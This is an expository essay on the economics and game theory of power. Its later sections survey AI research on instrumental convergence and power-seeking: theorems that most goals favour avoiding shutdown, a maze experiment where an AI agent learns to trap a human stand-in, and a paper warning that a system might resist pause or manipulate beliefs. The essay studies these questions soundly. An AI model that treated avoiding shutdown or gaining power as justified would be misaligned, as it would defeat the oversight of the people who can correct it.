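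The model shows that coercion need not leave everybody worse off than they could have been, but coercion can still reduce the total. Suppose Ben lives in a cottage worth 100 to him, and Ann, who is stronger, lives in a flat worth 50 to her. She would value the cottage at 60, and he would value the flat at only 10. If she makes him swap, their total falls from 150 to 70, even without a fight. The new arrangement is still Pareto efficient, because undoing it would leave Ann 10 worse off. In a market, Ann would have stayed in her flat, because she would have had to pay Ben at least 90 for a gain of 10. Coercion lets her take the cottage without compensating him.

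Even Pareto efficiency depends on what the model assumes about preferences and production. In the original model, people always prefer more of any good, up to the limit of what they can consume. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) relaxes this assumption. Suppose a strong woman wants shoes only in pairs and holds two left shoes and one right one. The spare left shoe is useless to her, but a weaker man who could use it cannot take it. It is wasted unless she gives it to him, which she has no reason to do. Piccione sees a similar problem with production, since a strong person may have his goods made in whatever way suits him, even when another way would give him just as much and leave more for others.

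The woman with the spare shoe doesn't care whether she keeps it, but someone who enjoyed having more than other people would have a reason to. Piccione and Rubinstein mention status, ostentation and influence as reasons why people want ever more wealth, but leave them out of the model, as standard market theory does.

### Forced labour

Real coercion does have costs, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, ask who bears them. In their model, an employer first pays for "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly judges and anything else that makes it harder for a worker to refuse a job. He then offers terms that set her pay if the work succeeds and her punishment if it fails. If she accepts, she decides how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely. She has no savings, so he can't fine her.

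Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker in this model, and the money spent on guns is only part of the loss. Suppose the work succeeds 60% of the time, and the employer buys guns that make refusing the job worse for the worker by 10. She will now accept a job that is also worse by 10, so he pays her 10 less when the work succeeds and punishes her by 10 more when it fails. She loses 10 either way, but he gains 10 only when the work succeeds, which is 6 on average. If the guns cost him 2, he is 4 better off and their combined welfare falls by 6. Even if the guns were free, it would fall by 4, because the extra punishment after a failure hurts her without earning him anything.

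(The example holds her effort fixed. In the full model, she works harder under coercion, and very cheap guns lead the employer to demand more effort than the output is worth.)

If the worker had savings to hand over, or the employer could dictate how hard she worked, he would gain exactly what she lost, and the only waste would be the cost of the guns. The claim that fighting rather than coercion causes the loss is therefore too narrow. Coercion is wasteful whenever it destroys something, whether through spending on weapons, ruined crops or pain that benefits nobody. Whatever the coercer takes is only a transfer, though, like the cottage, it may be worth much less to him than to the person who lost it.

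Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, also modelled pain as an incentive, and found that employers inflict it on people with bad alternatives. He offered this as a reason why employers beat child labourers but not adults during the industrial revolution. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that coercion typically improves efficiency in Chwe's model, the opposite of their own result. In Chwe's model, the employer can't change what happens to a worker who refuses the job, so he can use coercion only to motivate her once she has accepted. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, most of the harm comes from making refusal worse. Coercion can therefore appear efficient in a study that starts with people who are already trapped, because the study leaves out the harm done in trapping them.

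In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers produce more, and the employers with the most productive businesses coerce them hardest, so output is a poor guide to whether coercion creates or destroys welfare. This result gives some support to what the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found, that slaves in the American South were highly productive. But it contradicts the inference they drew, that slavery may have been economically efficient.

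### When another person's gain counts as a loss

Everybody in these models wants goods for themselves and is indifferent to what others have. Many people also care about how they compare. A simple way to include this is to let Ann's utility be her own payoff in money minus *b* times Ben's, and Ben's utility be his own minus *b* times hers:

*U*(Ann) = Ann's money − *b* × Ben's money

Here *b* measures the taste for *relative standing*. Suppose the two are offered a deal worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and both get nothing if either refuses. Ben's utility from the deal is 1 − 3*b*, so he refuses if *b* is above 1/3.

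| *b* | Ann's utility from the deal | Ben's utility from the deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

For any outcome, the two players' utilities add up to (1 − *b*) times the total money. At *b* = 1, this sum is always zero, so every two-player game with money payoffs becomes zero-sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Two players with a *b* of 1 have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because their payoffs are equal in both cases.

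When *b* is below 1, a taste for relative standing rules out lopsided deals but allows balanced ones. At *b* = 1/2, Ben refuses the split of 3 and 1, but both he and Ann would accept 2 and 2, so she can save the deal by giving up some of her share. When *b* is above 1, the total changes sign, and both players would rather each lose 10 than stay as they are.

People can differ in *b*. If Ann's is *b*₁ and Ben's is *b*₂, a deal from which both earn money can please them both only if Ann's gain is between *b*₁ and 1/*b*₂ times Ben's. No such deal is possible once *b*₁ × *b*₂ reaches 1. If Ann has a *b* of 2, she and Ben are complete adversaries even if his is only 1/2. A mildly competitive person can still cooperate with most people, but may find it impossible to cooperate with a very envious one.

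The taste for relative standing is separate from the taste for power over others. Gidseg's benevolent participants bought control over another person's earnings and used it only to raise them, so people can want control without wanting others to lose.

### Power as a positional good

The economist Ugo Pagano argued in 1999 that power is a *positional good*, one whose value to its holder depends on others having less of it. He classified goods by how much other people can consume when one person does. Only one person can eat a given bite of an apple, while a lighthouse can guide many ships equally well. Power requires some people to obey others' orders, and Pagano counted obeying as consuming a negative amount of power. The positive and negative amounts cancel, so a society can't produce more power for everyone.

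Economists expect people to spend too much on positional goods, whereas they expect too little investment in lighthouses, where most of the benefit goes to others. The overspending occurs because each person ignores the harm she does to the people she passes in rank. Tullock's contest is an extreme case, in which all the spending at equilibrium leaves either contestant equally likely to come out ahead.

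Pagano's accounting works well for rank but is less convincing for power over others in general, because it treats being subject to power as the exact negative of having it. For the two people described earlier who each set the other's pay, net consumption of power is zero by definition. Yet both are better off than if neither had any say if they enjoy setting pay more than they mind having theirs set, and both are worse off if they mind it more.

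### The debate over relative gains

Political scientists argued about a formula much like Ann's in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1988, Joseph Grieco expressed the Realists' concern with relative position as an equation in which a state's utility is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. He thought states mostly want to stop others from pulling ahead, because a partner may later become an enemy, and that this concern makes cooperation harder than liberal theorists assumed.

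Grieco's equation is a rescaled version of the earlier one. Dividing it by 1 + *k* gives *V* minus *k*/(1 + *k*) times *W*, so *b* equals *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 1/2 corresponds to a *b* of 1/3, the point at which Ben starts to refuse 3 and 1. However large *k* gets, *b* stays below 1, so states of the kind Grieco described can always agree to an equal division of gains, even though they may reject many unequal ones.

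Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states can behave as if they cared about relative gains even when they don't. Relative gains affect their behavior when one state can use its advantage to attack the other, which depends on the cost of war. Suppose two states have 10 units each, and a deal would raise them to 13 and 11. If they fight after the deal, the winner takes everything that survives, and each state's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its resources. The richer state would have a 58% chance of winning.

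If war destroys 10% of all resources, the richer state can expect 12.6 from attacking and 13 from peace. It stays at peace, so the poorer state can safely take the deal and keep its 11. If war destroys only 5%, the richer state can expect 13.3 from attacking, so it would attack. The poorer state foresees this and turns the deal down, because it can expect only 9.5 if it is attacked and 10 without the deal. In both cases the poorer state wants only to have as many resources as possible. It refuses the deal because it fears its partner would use the extra resources to attack, though an observer might conclude that it was jealous of its partner's 13.

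The same ambiguity arises when a department head blocks a colleague's promotion. She may fear that he would interfere with her department, or she may want to outrank him. A guarantee that he couldn't interfere would end her objection only in the first case.

Duncan Snidal, also in 1991, asked what happens when there are more than two states. In a simplified version of his argument, each state's utility is its own payoff minus *b* times the average payoff of all the others. If *b* is 1, a deal that gives two states a payoff of 1 each and the rest nothing adds no utility for either partner when they are the only two states. With three states, it adds 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for each partner, and with eleven it adds 0.9. Even a deal that gives one partner 3 and the other 1 becomes attractive to the lesser partner once there are at least five states. A state that refuses all such deals will fall behind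 those that accept them, so the wish to get ahead can be a reason to cooperate.

The utilities of all the states in this example still add up to zero, since the partners gain at the expense of the states left out. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) study alliances of this kind in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

But getting an alliance started may be difficult. In one example from Hughes and colleagues, three players each choose one of two actions. If all three match, each gets a third of the prize. Otherwise, the player who differs gets nothing and the other two share the prize equally. If the third player always makes the same choice, the other two can get half each by both choosing the opposite action, but if only one of them does so, that player gets nothing. They also generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random and found that in 54%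 of them, one player's fixed behaviour could put the other two in a dilemma, where greed or fear might stop them from cooperating. Snidal's result therefore removes one obstacle to agreement among many states, but they still face the ordinary problem of trusting each other.

The value of *b* may also change as the players deal with each other. Read observes that formal game theory treats preferences as fixed, while theorists as different as Arendt and Michel Foucault focused on how power relations change what people want. Two colleagues might apply for the same post only because they want a better salary, but after a bitter campaign they might care a good deal about seeing each other fail.

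### Winning for its own sake

Both a taste for relative standing and a taste for winning make contests more wasteful. If Ann and Ben each care about their own money minus *b* times the other's, winning the prize of 100 also keeps it from the other player, so it is worth 100(1 + *b*) to each of them, and each spends 25(1 + *b*). If instead they each enjoy winning, and the enjoyment is worth another 100, they behave as though the prize were 200 and spend 50 each, which together equals the whole prize.

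| What each player wants | Each spends | Money each expects | Value of the contest to each | Value of an even split to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Own money minus half the rival's | 37.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Own money minus all the rival's | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Money, with winning worth another 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The monetary outcome is the same in the last two rows, where the players destroy a prize they could have shared. By their own standards, though, neither pair is worse off than if they had shared it. Players who care only about the gap between them finish level either way. Those who love winning get as much from the excitement as they would have got from half the money, and if winning were worth more than another 100 to them, they would turn down an even split and fight.

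In most experiments on contests, participants spend more than the equilibrium for people who care only about money, according to a review by the economist Sheremeta. They still respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts, for example by spending more when the prize is larger. In 30 experiments that Sheremeta compared, the median excess over the equilibrium was 72%. If Ann and Ben overspent by that much, each would spend 43, and together they would use up 86 of the 100. To explain this, winning would have to be worth an extra 72 to each of them, which means a *b* of 0.72.

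A contest for a worthless prize can distinguish these explanations, which spending alone can't. Winning such a prize doesn't keep any money from the rival, so someone who cares about relative earnings should spend nothing, while someone who enjoys winning should still spend something. In an experiment published in 2010, Sheremeta gave participants some money and let them bid for a prize worth nothing, after which they would learn whether they had won. More than 40% bid something.

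This is fairly good evidence that many people value winning as such. It also fits with the Power Game, where hardly any students paid to leave player B with less, so a *b* of 0.72 would be surprisingly high for the average person. But as with the bids for worthless points in Gidseg's experiment, a few participants may have bid for the worthless prize because they were bored or curious, or thought the experimenter wanted them to. And more than half bid nothing, so a love of winning can't explain why *everyone* overspends. In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown ran contests in which the result also affected losers connected to the winner, and they too suggest that people differ in how much they enjoy winning.

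Some of the overspending probably comes from confusion. *That's the ticket* compared the usual laboratory contest with a raffle, in which participants buy numbered tickets and can see how the draw works. Opening bids were lower in the raffle, which shouldn't happen if people overspent only because they enjoy winning.

Rules can also limit the damage from a love of winning more easily than the damage from a taste for relative standing. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to spend no more than 5 each on their campaigns. Each still wins half the time. If winning itself is worth another 100 to each of them, the limit raises the value of the contest to each from 50 to 95, so both should welcome it. If each cares only about the difference between their earnings, the limit is worth nothing to either of them, because it raises both their expected earnings equally, from 0 to 45.

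## Power as a means: agents that seek it without wanting it

Ann and Ben might compete just as hard if neither of them enjoyed winning or cared what the other earned, because whoever gets the post can do more afterwards. In Russell's terms, they would want power as a means rather than as an end. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to work out exactly when an agent that doesn't want power for its own sake will pursue it anyway. Nick Bostrom and others had argued that some means, such as resources and survival, help with so many different goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them, which is called *instrumental convergence*. Sceptics replied that this projects human instincts onto machines.

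### A measure of having options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the argument with mathematics. In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of *states*, and an agent's actions lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The POWER of a state *s* is then

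POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, and the average covers a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction converts a total over the whole future into an amount per step. For example, a reward of 1 at every later step is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 1.

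Suppose a robot can turn left into a lobby with one room beyond it, or right into a lobby with three. Once it enters a room, it stays there. If we draw each room's reward at random between 0 and 1, the left lobby has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right lobby has a POWER of 3/4, because the robot can pick the highest of three draws, and three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four stretches of equal average length. With *n* rooms, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before.

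The robot knows its own goal, and we average over possible goals only because we don't. If it wants the second room on the right, it turns right and never uses the other two rooms there. By Turner and colleagues' definition it has still sought power, since it chose the action that leads to higher POWER. Gidseg's participants paid extra for options they left unused, but the robot gets its unused options as a side effect of going where it wants to go, so it doesn't even have to regard power as a means.

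### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the robot turns right for three goals out of four. This calculation assumes that each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. To avoid this assumption, Turner and colleagues took an arbitrary reward function and considered every way of shuffling its values among the states. Roughly, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if it is optimal for at least as many of these shuffled versions as the alternative is.

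If the rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to arrange the numbers. The 4 is on the left in six of them and on the right in 18. The proof takes any arrangement that favours left and swaps the left room's number with that of a room on the right, which makes right better. Every arrangement that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. In this example there are three possible swaps, so the ratio is three to one.

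The theorem requires the options on one side to contain a copy of the options on the other, as three rooms contain a copy of one room. Real environments seldom meet this condition. Turner and colleagues give a more widely applicable version for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, so that only the states where they can end up matter. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it keeps access to thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards to states, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The same reasoning applies to an agent that its designers can switch off, if being off is a single state that it can never leave.

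Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that seeking POWER is not always best for most goals, because POWER is an average across goals, while "most" is a count of them. Suppose an explorer has one of ten equally likely goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, a small boat would score 0.6 on nine of the goals and 0 on the tenth, while a ship would score 0.55 on the same nine and 1 on the tenth. The ship has the higher average, 0.595 against 0.54, but the boat is better for nine of the ten goals.

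### How much power-seeking the theorem predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a highly intelligent agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He found a bias towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave less to chance or allow more options later. He did not find a general bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself, and concluded that these results give at best weak support to the fear that such agents would cause catastrophe by default.

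A longer corridor shows how weak a bias can be. Suppose the robot faces 100 doors, 99 of which lead to one room each and one of which leads to three. The door with three rooms is three times as likely as any other door to hide the best room, but the robot still chooses it for only 3 goals in 102. Turner and colleagues' theorem compares actions in pairs, and an action can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely overall.

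If one of those 102 rooms is the off state, however, the robot avoids it for 101 goals out of 102. The reasoning therefore supports the prediction that an agent will avoid one particular ending far more strongly than the prediction that it will seize one particular resource.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that artificial agents are likely to seek so much power that they disempower humanity. An agent that keeps three rooms open instead of one has sought power in the formal sense without harming anyone. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, but he does not present this as a theorem.

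Another difficulty is that nobody chooses an agent's goals by shuffling rewards. If we shuffled a delivery robot's rewards, most versions would reward it for leaving parcels in odd places, and no company would build those. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good rewards and that some shuffled versions are likelier than others in practice. They answer that it may still be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but counting reward functions cannot establish it because it is a claim about engineering.

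Turner's thesis predates both philosophers' papers but contains a partial reply to them. It extends the results from perfectly optimal agents to any procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. He argues that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable, which helps answer the charge that the theorems cover only ideal agents. He also shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake, so the tendency need not be slight. This helps answer Gallow's charge of weakness in cases where one action closes off nearly every option. Neither result answers the objection about shuffling, because a count of settings, like a count of goals, is not a probability.

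Turner himself now warns that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception. The warning appears on his website in a note above a post on power among several agents by Jacob Stavrianos, whom he mentored. Rewards during training shape an agent's internal workings, and the trained agent may not pursue reward at all. If so, we learn less about a trained system from knowing which actions are optimal for a reward function than the theorems' early readers supposed.

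### From power to act to power over others

POWER measures an agent's power to act, not its power over others, and there were no other agents in the corridor with the robot. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

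To model power over others, we have to add other agents, something scarce that they all need, and goals that they can't all achieve at once. Suppose two workers share one van. Whoever has the van can reach any of three sites, and the other can reach only one on foot. If each worker's rewards are random, as the robot's were, the driver's POWER is 3/4 and the walker's is 1/2. Taking the keys moves 1/4 from one worker to the other and leaves the total at 5/4. It also gives the new driver power over the walker, because the driver decides whether to offer a lift. Both workers therefore have a reason to take the keys even if neither wants power over the other.

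A second van would raise the total POWER to 3/2 and remove the reason. A shared goal would do the same, because two people who always want to visit the same site can travel together, and each then has a POWER of 3/4 whoever drives.

### When total POWER is constant

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, made this relationship between goals and power more precise. (These are the usernames of Stavrianos and Turner.) They considered games in which everybody acts once, at the same time. A player's POWER is the most she could expect to get by changing only her own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs, averaged over the goals she might have.

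Their theorem applies to constant-sum games, in which the payoffs add up to some number *c* whatever the players want and do. The players' POWER then adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium. To see why, let *b*ᵢ be player *i*'s POWER and *p*ᵢ the payoff she can expect from the strategy she is actually using. Her best strategy can't be worse than her actual one, so *b*ᵢ is at least *p*ᵢ. Adding up over all the players gives

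*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *c*

The two sides are equal only if *b*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ for everybody. In that case nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy, so the strategies are by definition a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so that *c* is 0. At the equilibrium, Alice and Bob each toss their coin. Neither can expect more than 0 whatever they do, so their total POWER is 0. Now suppose both always play heads. Alice wins by matching and gets 1, the most she can get. Bob gets −1, but could get 1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2, even though their payoffs still add up to 0.

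The excess over *c* is the amount the players fail to take, which here is the 2 that Bob would gain by switching. Similarly, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could in principle exploit the other's mistakes. The authors suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as players improve, until one player can gain it only at another's expense.

This is at most a tendency. The theorem guarantees that total POWER is lowest at equilibrium, but some improvements along the way leave it unchanged. If Bob notices his mistake and switches to tails, the total stays at 2, because now Alice, instead of Bob, could gain 2 by switching. The measure also considers only what players can do alone. In the three-player game from Hughes and colleagues, where all three match and share the prize equally, total POWER equals the prize, although any two players could take all of it by acting together.

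When players have common interests, equilibrium no longer fixes their total POWER. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 1 if their coins match and 0 if they don't. If both play heads, each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both toss their coins, neither can expect more than 1/2, and the total is 1. Both are equilibria. midco and TurnTrout suspected that when all players have identical rewards, each player's POWER is as high as it could be, but this isn't true of the coin-tossing equilibrium. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, makes the weaker claim that the combination of actions with the highest common payoff is also best for each player individually.

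A reader called adamShimi commented under the original post that the theorem seemed obvious, since playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had at first believed total POWER in such games would always be constant, and had been surprised to learn otherwise. After going back to the proof, adamShimi thought Turner had first understood POWER as measuring whether a player will win, whereas it measures how well a player could do if the others kept their strategies fixed. He admitted that he had missed this on his first reading, and became somewhat more enthusiastic.

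Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it odd that a group has more total POWER the worse everybody plays, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner objected that this would make a varying quantity look constant. Felsenthal and Machover had made a similar complaint about voting indices that always add up to 1. Kokotajlo's discomfort is still reasonable, because much of the POWER in a game between bad players consists of opportunities that nobody will take, and a player trying to predict the outcome should care little about them.

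### Two agents in a maze

The theorem covers only agents whose goals are completely opposed. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied agents with unrelated goals by putting two simulated agents in a maze of 31 squares. Agent H, which stands for a human, first learned the best way to behave for each of many random goals, as if it were alone. The researchers then froze H's behaviour, and agent A, which stands for a powerful AI, learned the best way to behave in H's presence. They calculated each agent's POWER for all 961 combinations of positions and checked whether the combinations that gave one agent more POWER gave the other less.

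They were, on the whole, as the negative correlations between the two agents' POWER show.

| How far ahead the agents plan | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

H's POWER was generally lower when A stood at a junction, where A had more choices. Forbidding the agents to share a square partly aligned the short-sighted agents' POWER, since both lost options when they stood next to each other. The same rule made the far-sighted agents' POWER more opposed. A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H's was low there. This advantage emerged fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. A valued being able to trap H, which is a form of power over H, even though it had no preference for power.

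Harris describes the series' results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in the settings the researchers examined. Those settings favour conflict in two ways. First, H never adapts to A, whereas a person who kept getting trapped in a corridor would presumably stop going there. Second, each agent's reward depends on the positions of both, so A's movements affect H's reward even when they can walk through each other. Similarly, two colleagues with unrelated temperature preferences would each gain from controlling a shared thermostat, but would have nothing to fight over if each had their own. On a smaller grid of nine squares, the correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

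### Paying to limit other agents' power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, designed agents that avoid giving others power over them. They measure one agent's power over another by how much it could reduce the other's expected reward by acting with hostile intent for a single step. If every action available to an agent would lower the other's reward by 10, the agent has no power by this measure, because the loss is unavoidable. Each agent maximises its reward for the task minus λ times the power that others have over it.

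In one of their games, two agents can each work openly, work behind a defence, or attack. Working openly earns an agent 3, or nothing if the other attacks. Working behind a defence earns 2 whatever the other does. An agent that works openly therefore gives the other a power of 3 over it, and values this option at 3 − 3λ. It prefers to work behind a defence if λ is above 1/3. If both agents do this, they earn a total of 4 instead of the 6 they would earn by both working openly, and neither has power over the other.

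This looks like the interference aversion that Neri and Rommeswinkel found in their bidders. But Li and Dennis prove that an agent with a given λ behaves exactly like one that cares only about the task and believes a partner will turn hostile for one step with probability λ. If an agent expects to be attacked one time in three, and an attack would leave it with nothing, it values a risky 3 the same as a safe 2, because 3 × 2/3 = 2. So paying to be free of others' power may be ordinary insurance rather than a sign of disliking that power. Neri and Rommeswinkel had tried to rule this out by measuring each bidder's attitude to risk separately.

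The penalty has to apply in every situation, including ones that should never arise. Suppose the agents prefer to work separately because a single failure on an assembly line would stop everyone. If they counted power only at the start, then after one agent failed, the others would have no further reason for caution and would form an assembly line with the agent that had just failed. Li and Dennis prove that a stable combination of strategies always exists when the penalty applies throughout. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained with the penalty gave one another less power than agents trained on the task alone.

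Turner's thesis proposes a different restraint, which limits the agent's own power. Under *attainable utility preservation*, an agent earns rewards for its task but loses some whenever it changes its ability to complete a range of other tasks. This penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent has less reason to collect options it doesn't need.

### Whether helping one person disempowers another

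Instead of limiting power, a designer might build an assistant that aims to increase someone else's. Many such proposals use *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions reveal about what will happen next. If a person is equally likely to open any of four doors and each leads to a different room, her choice gives two bits of information about where she ends up. If all four doors lead to the same room, her empowerment is zero. Unlike POWER, this measure uses no goals or rewards, so an assistant can increase it without knowing what the person wants.

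Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, asked what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps one user. They define the bystander's disempowerment as her empowerment with an assistant that acts at random minus her empowerment with the trained one. They prove that she is disempowered if the assistant makes enough choices that favour the user and reduce her empowerment. For example, if it makes 20 more such choices than the random assistant would, each reducing her empowerment by at least 0.1 bits, and she gains no more than 1.5 bits elsewhere, she must lose overall. This is mostly arithmetic, so the interesting question is how often it happens.

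They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid, in which boxes and walls obstruct a user and a bystander, each trying to reach their own goal. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
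|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander, whose empowerment played no part in its training. Greater ability didn't reliably make things worse, but it increased the effect of the choice of objective. The difference between the objectives was statistically clear only for the two most capable kinds of assistant. The assistants that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander, and the researchers suggest this was probably because her movements got in the way of the user's goal. The empowerment assistants assumed from the start that she would move at random, so they had less reason to stop her.

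In one layout the bystander began the game trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left her there because freeing her would not have helped the user. She lost empowerment compared with having a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but not compared with having no assistant. The rates in the table therefore depend on the baseline, as does whether an interaction counts as negative-sum. They also measure only how often the bystander lost empowerment, not whether her loss exceeded the user's gain, so they don't show whether their combined empowerment fell.

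Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts in which the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the others, but the user achieved considerably less. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they say that nothing in the problem determines the right weights.

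An assistant that served everybody would face the same choice on a larger scale. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes AI systems that aim to increase a long-term total of human power, and suggests that they might be safer than systems that maximise some other reward. In small simulations and simple worked cases, such a system would, for example, ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But the paper also warns that the system might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it. It would do these things only when they increased the human total, so a system that aimed only to increase human power could have a reason to keep its own. The paper leaves open whether such behaviour would then be undesirable.
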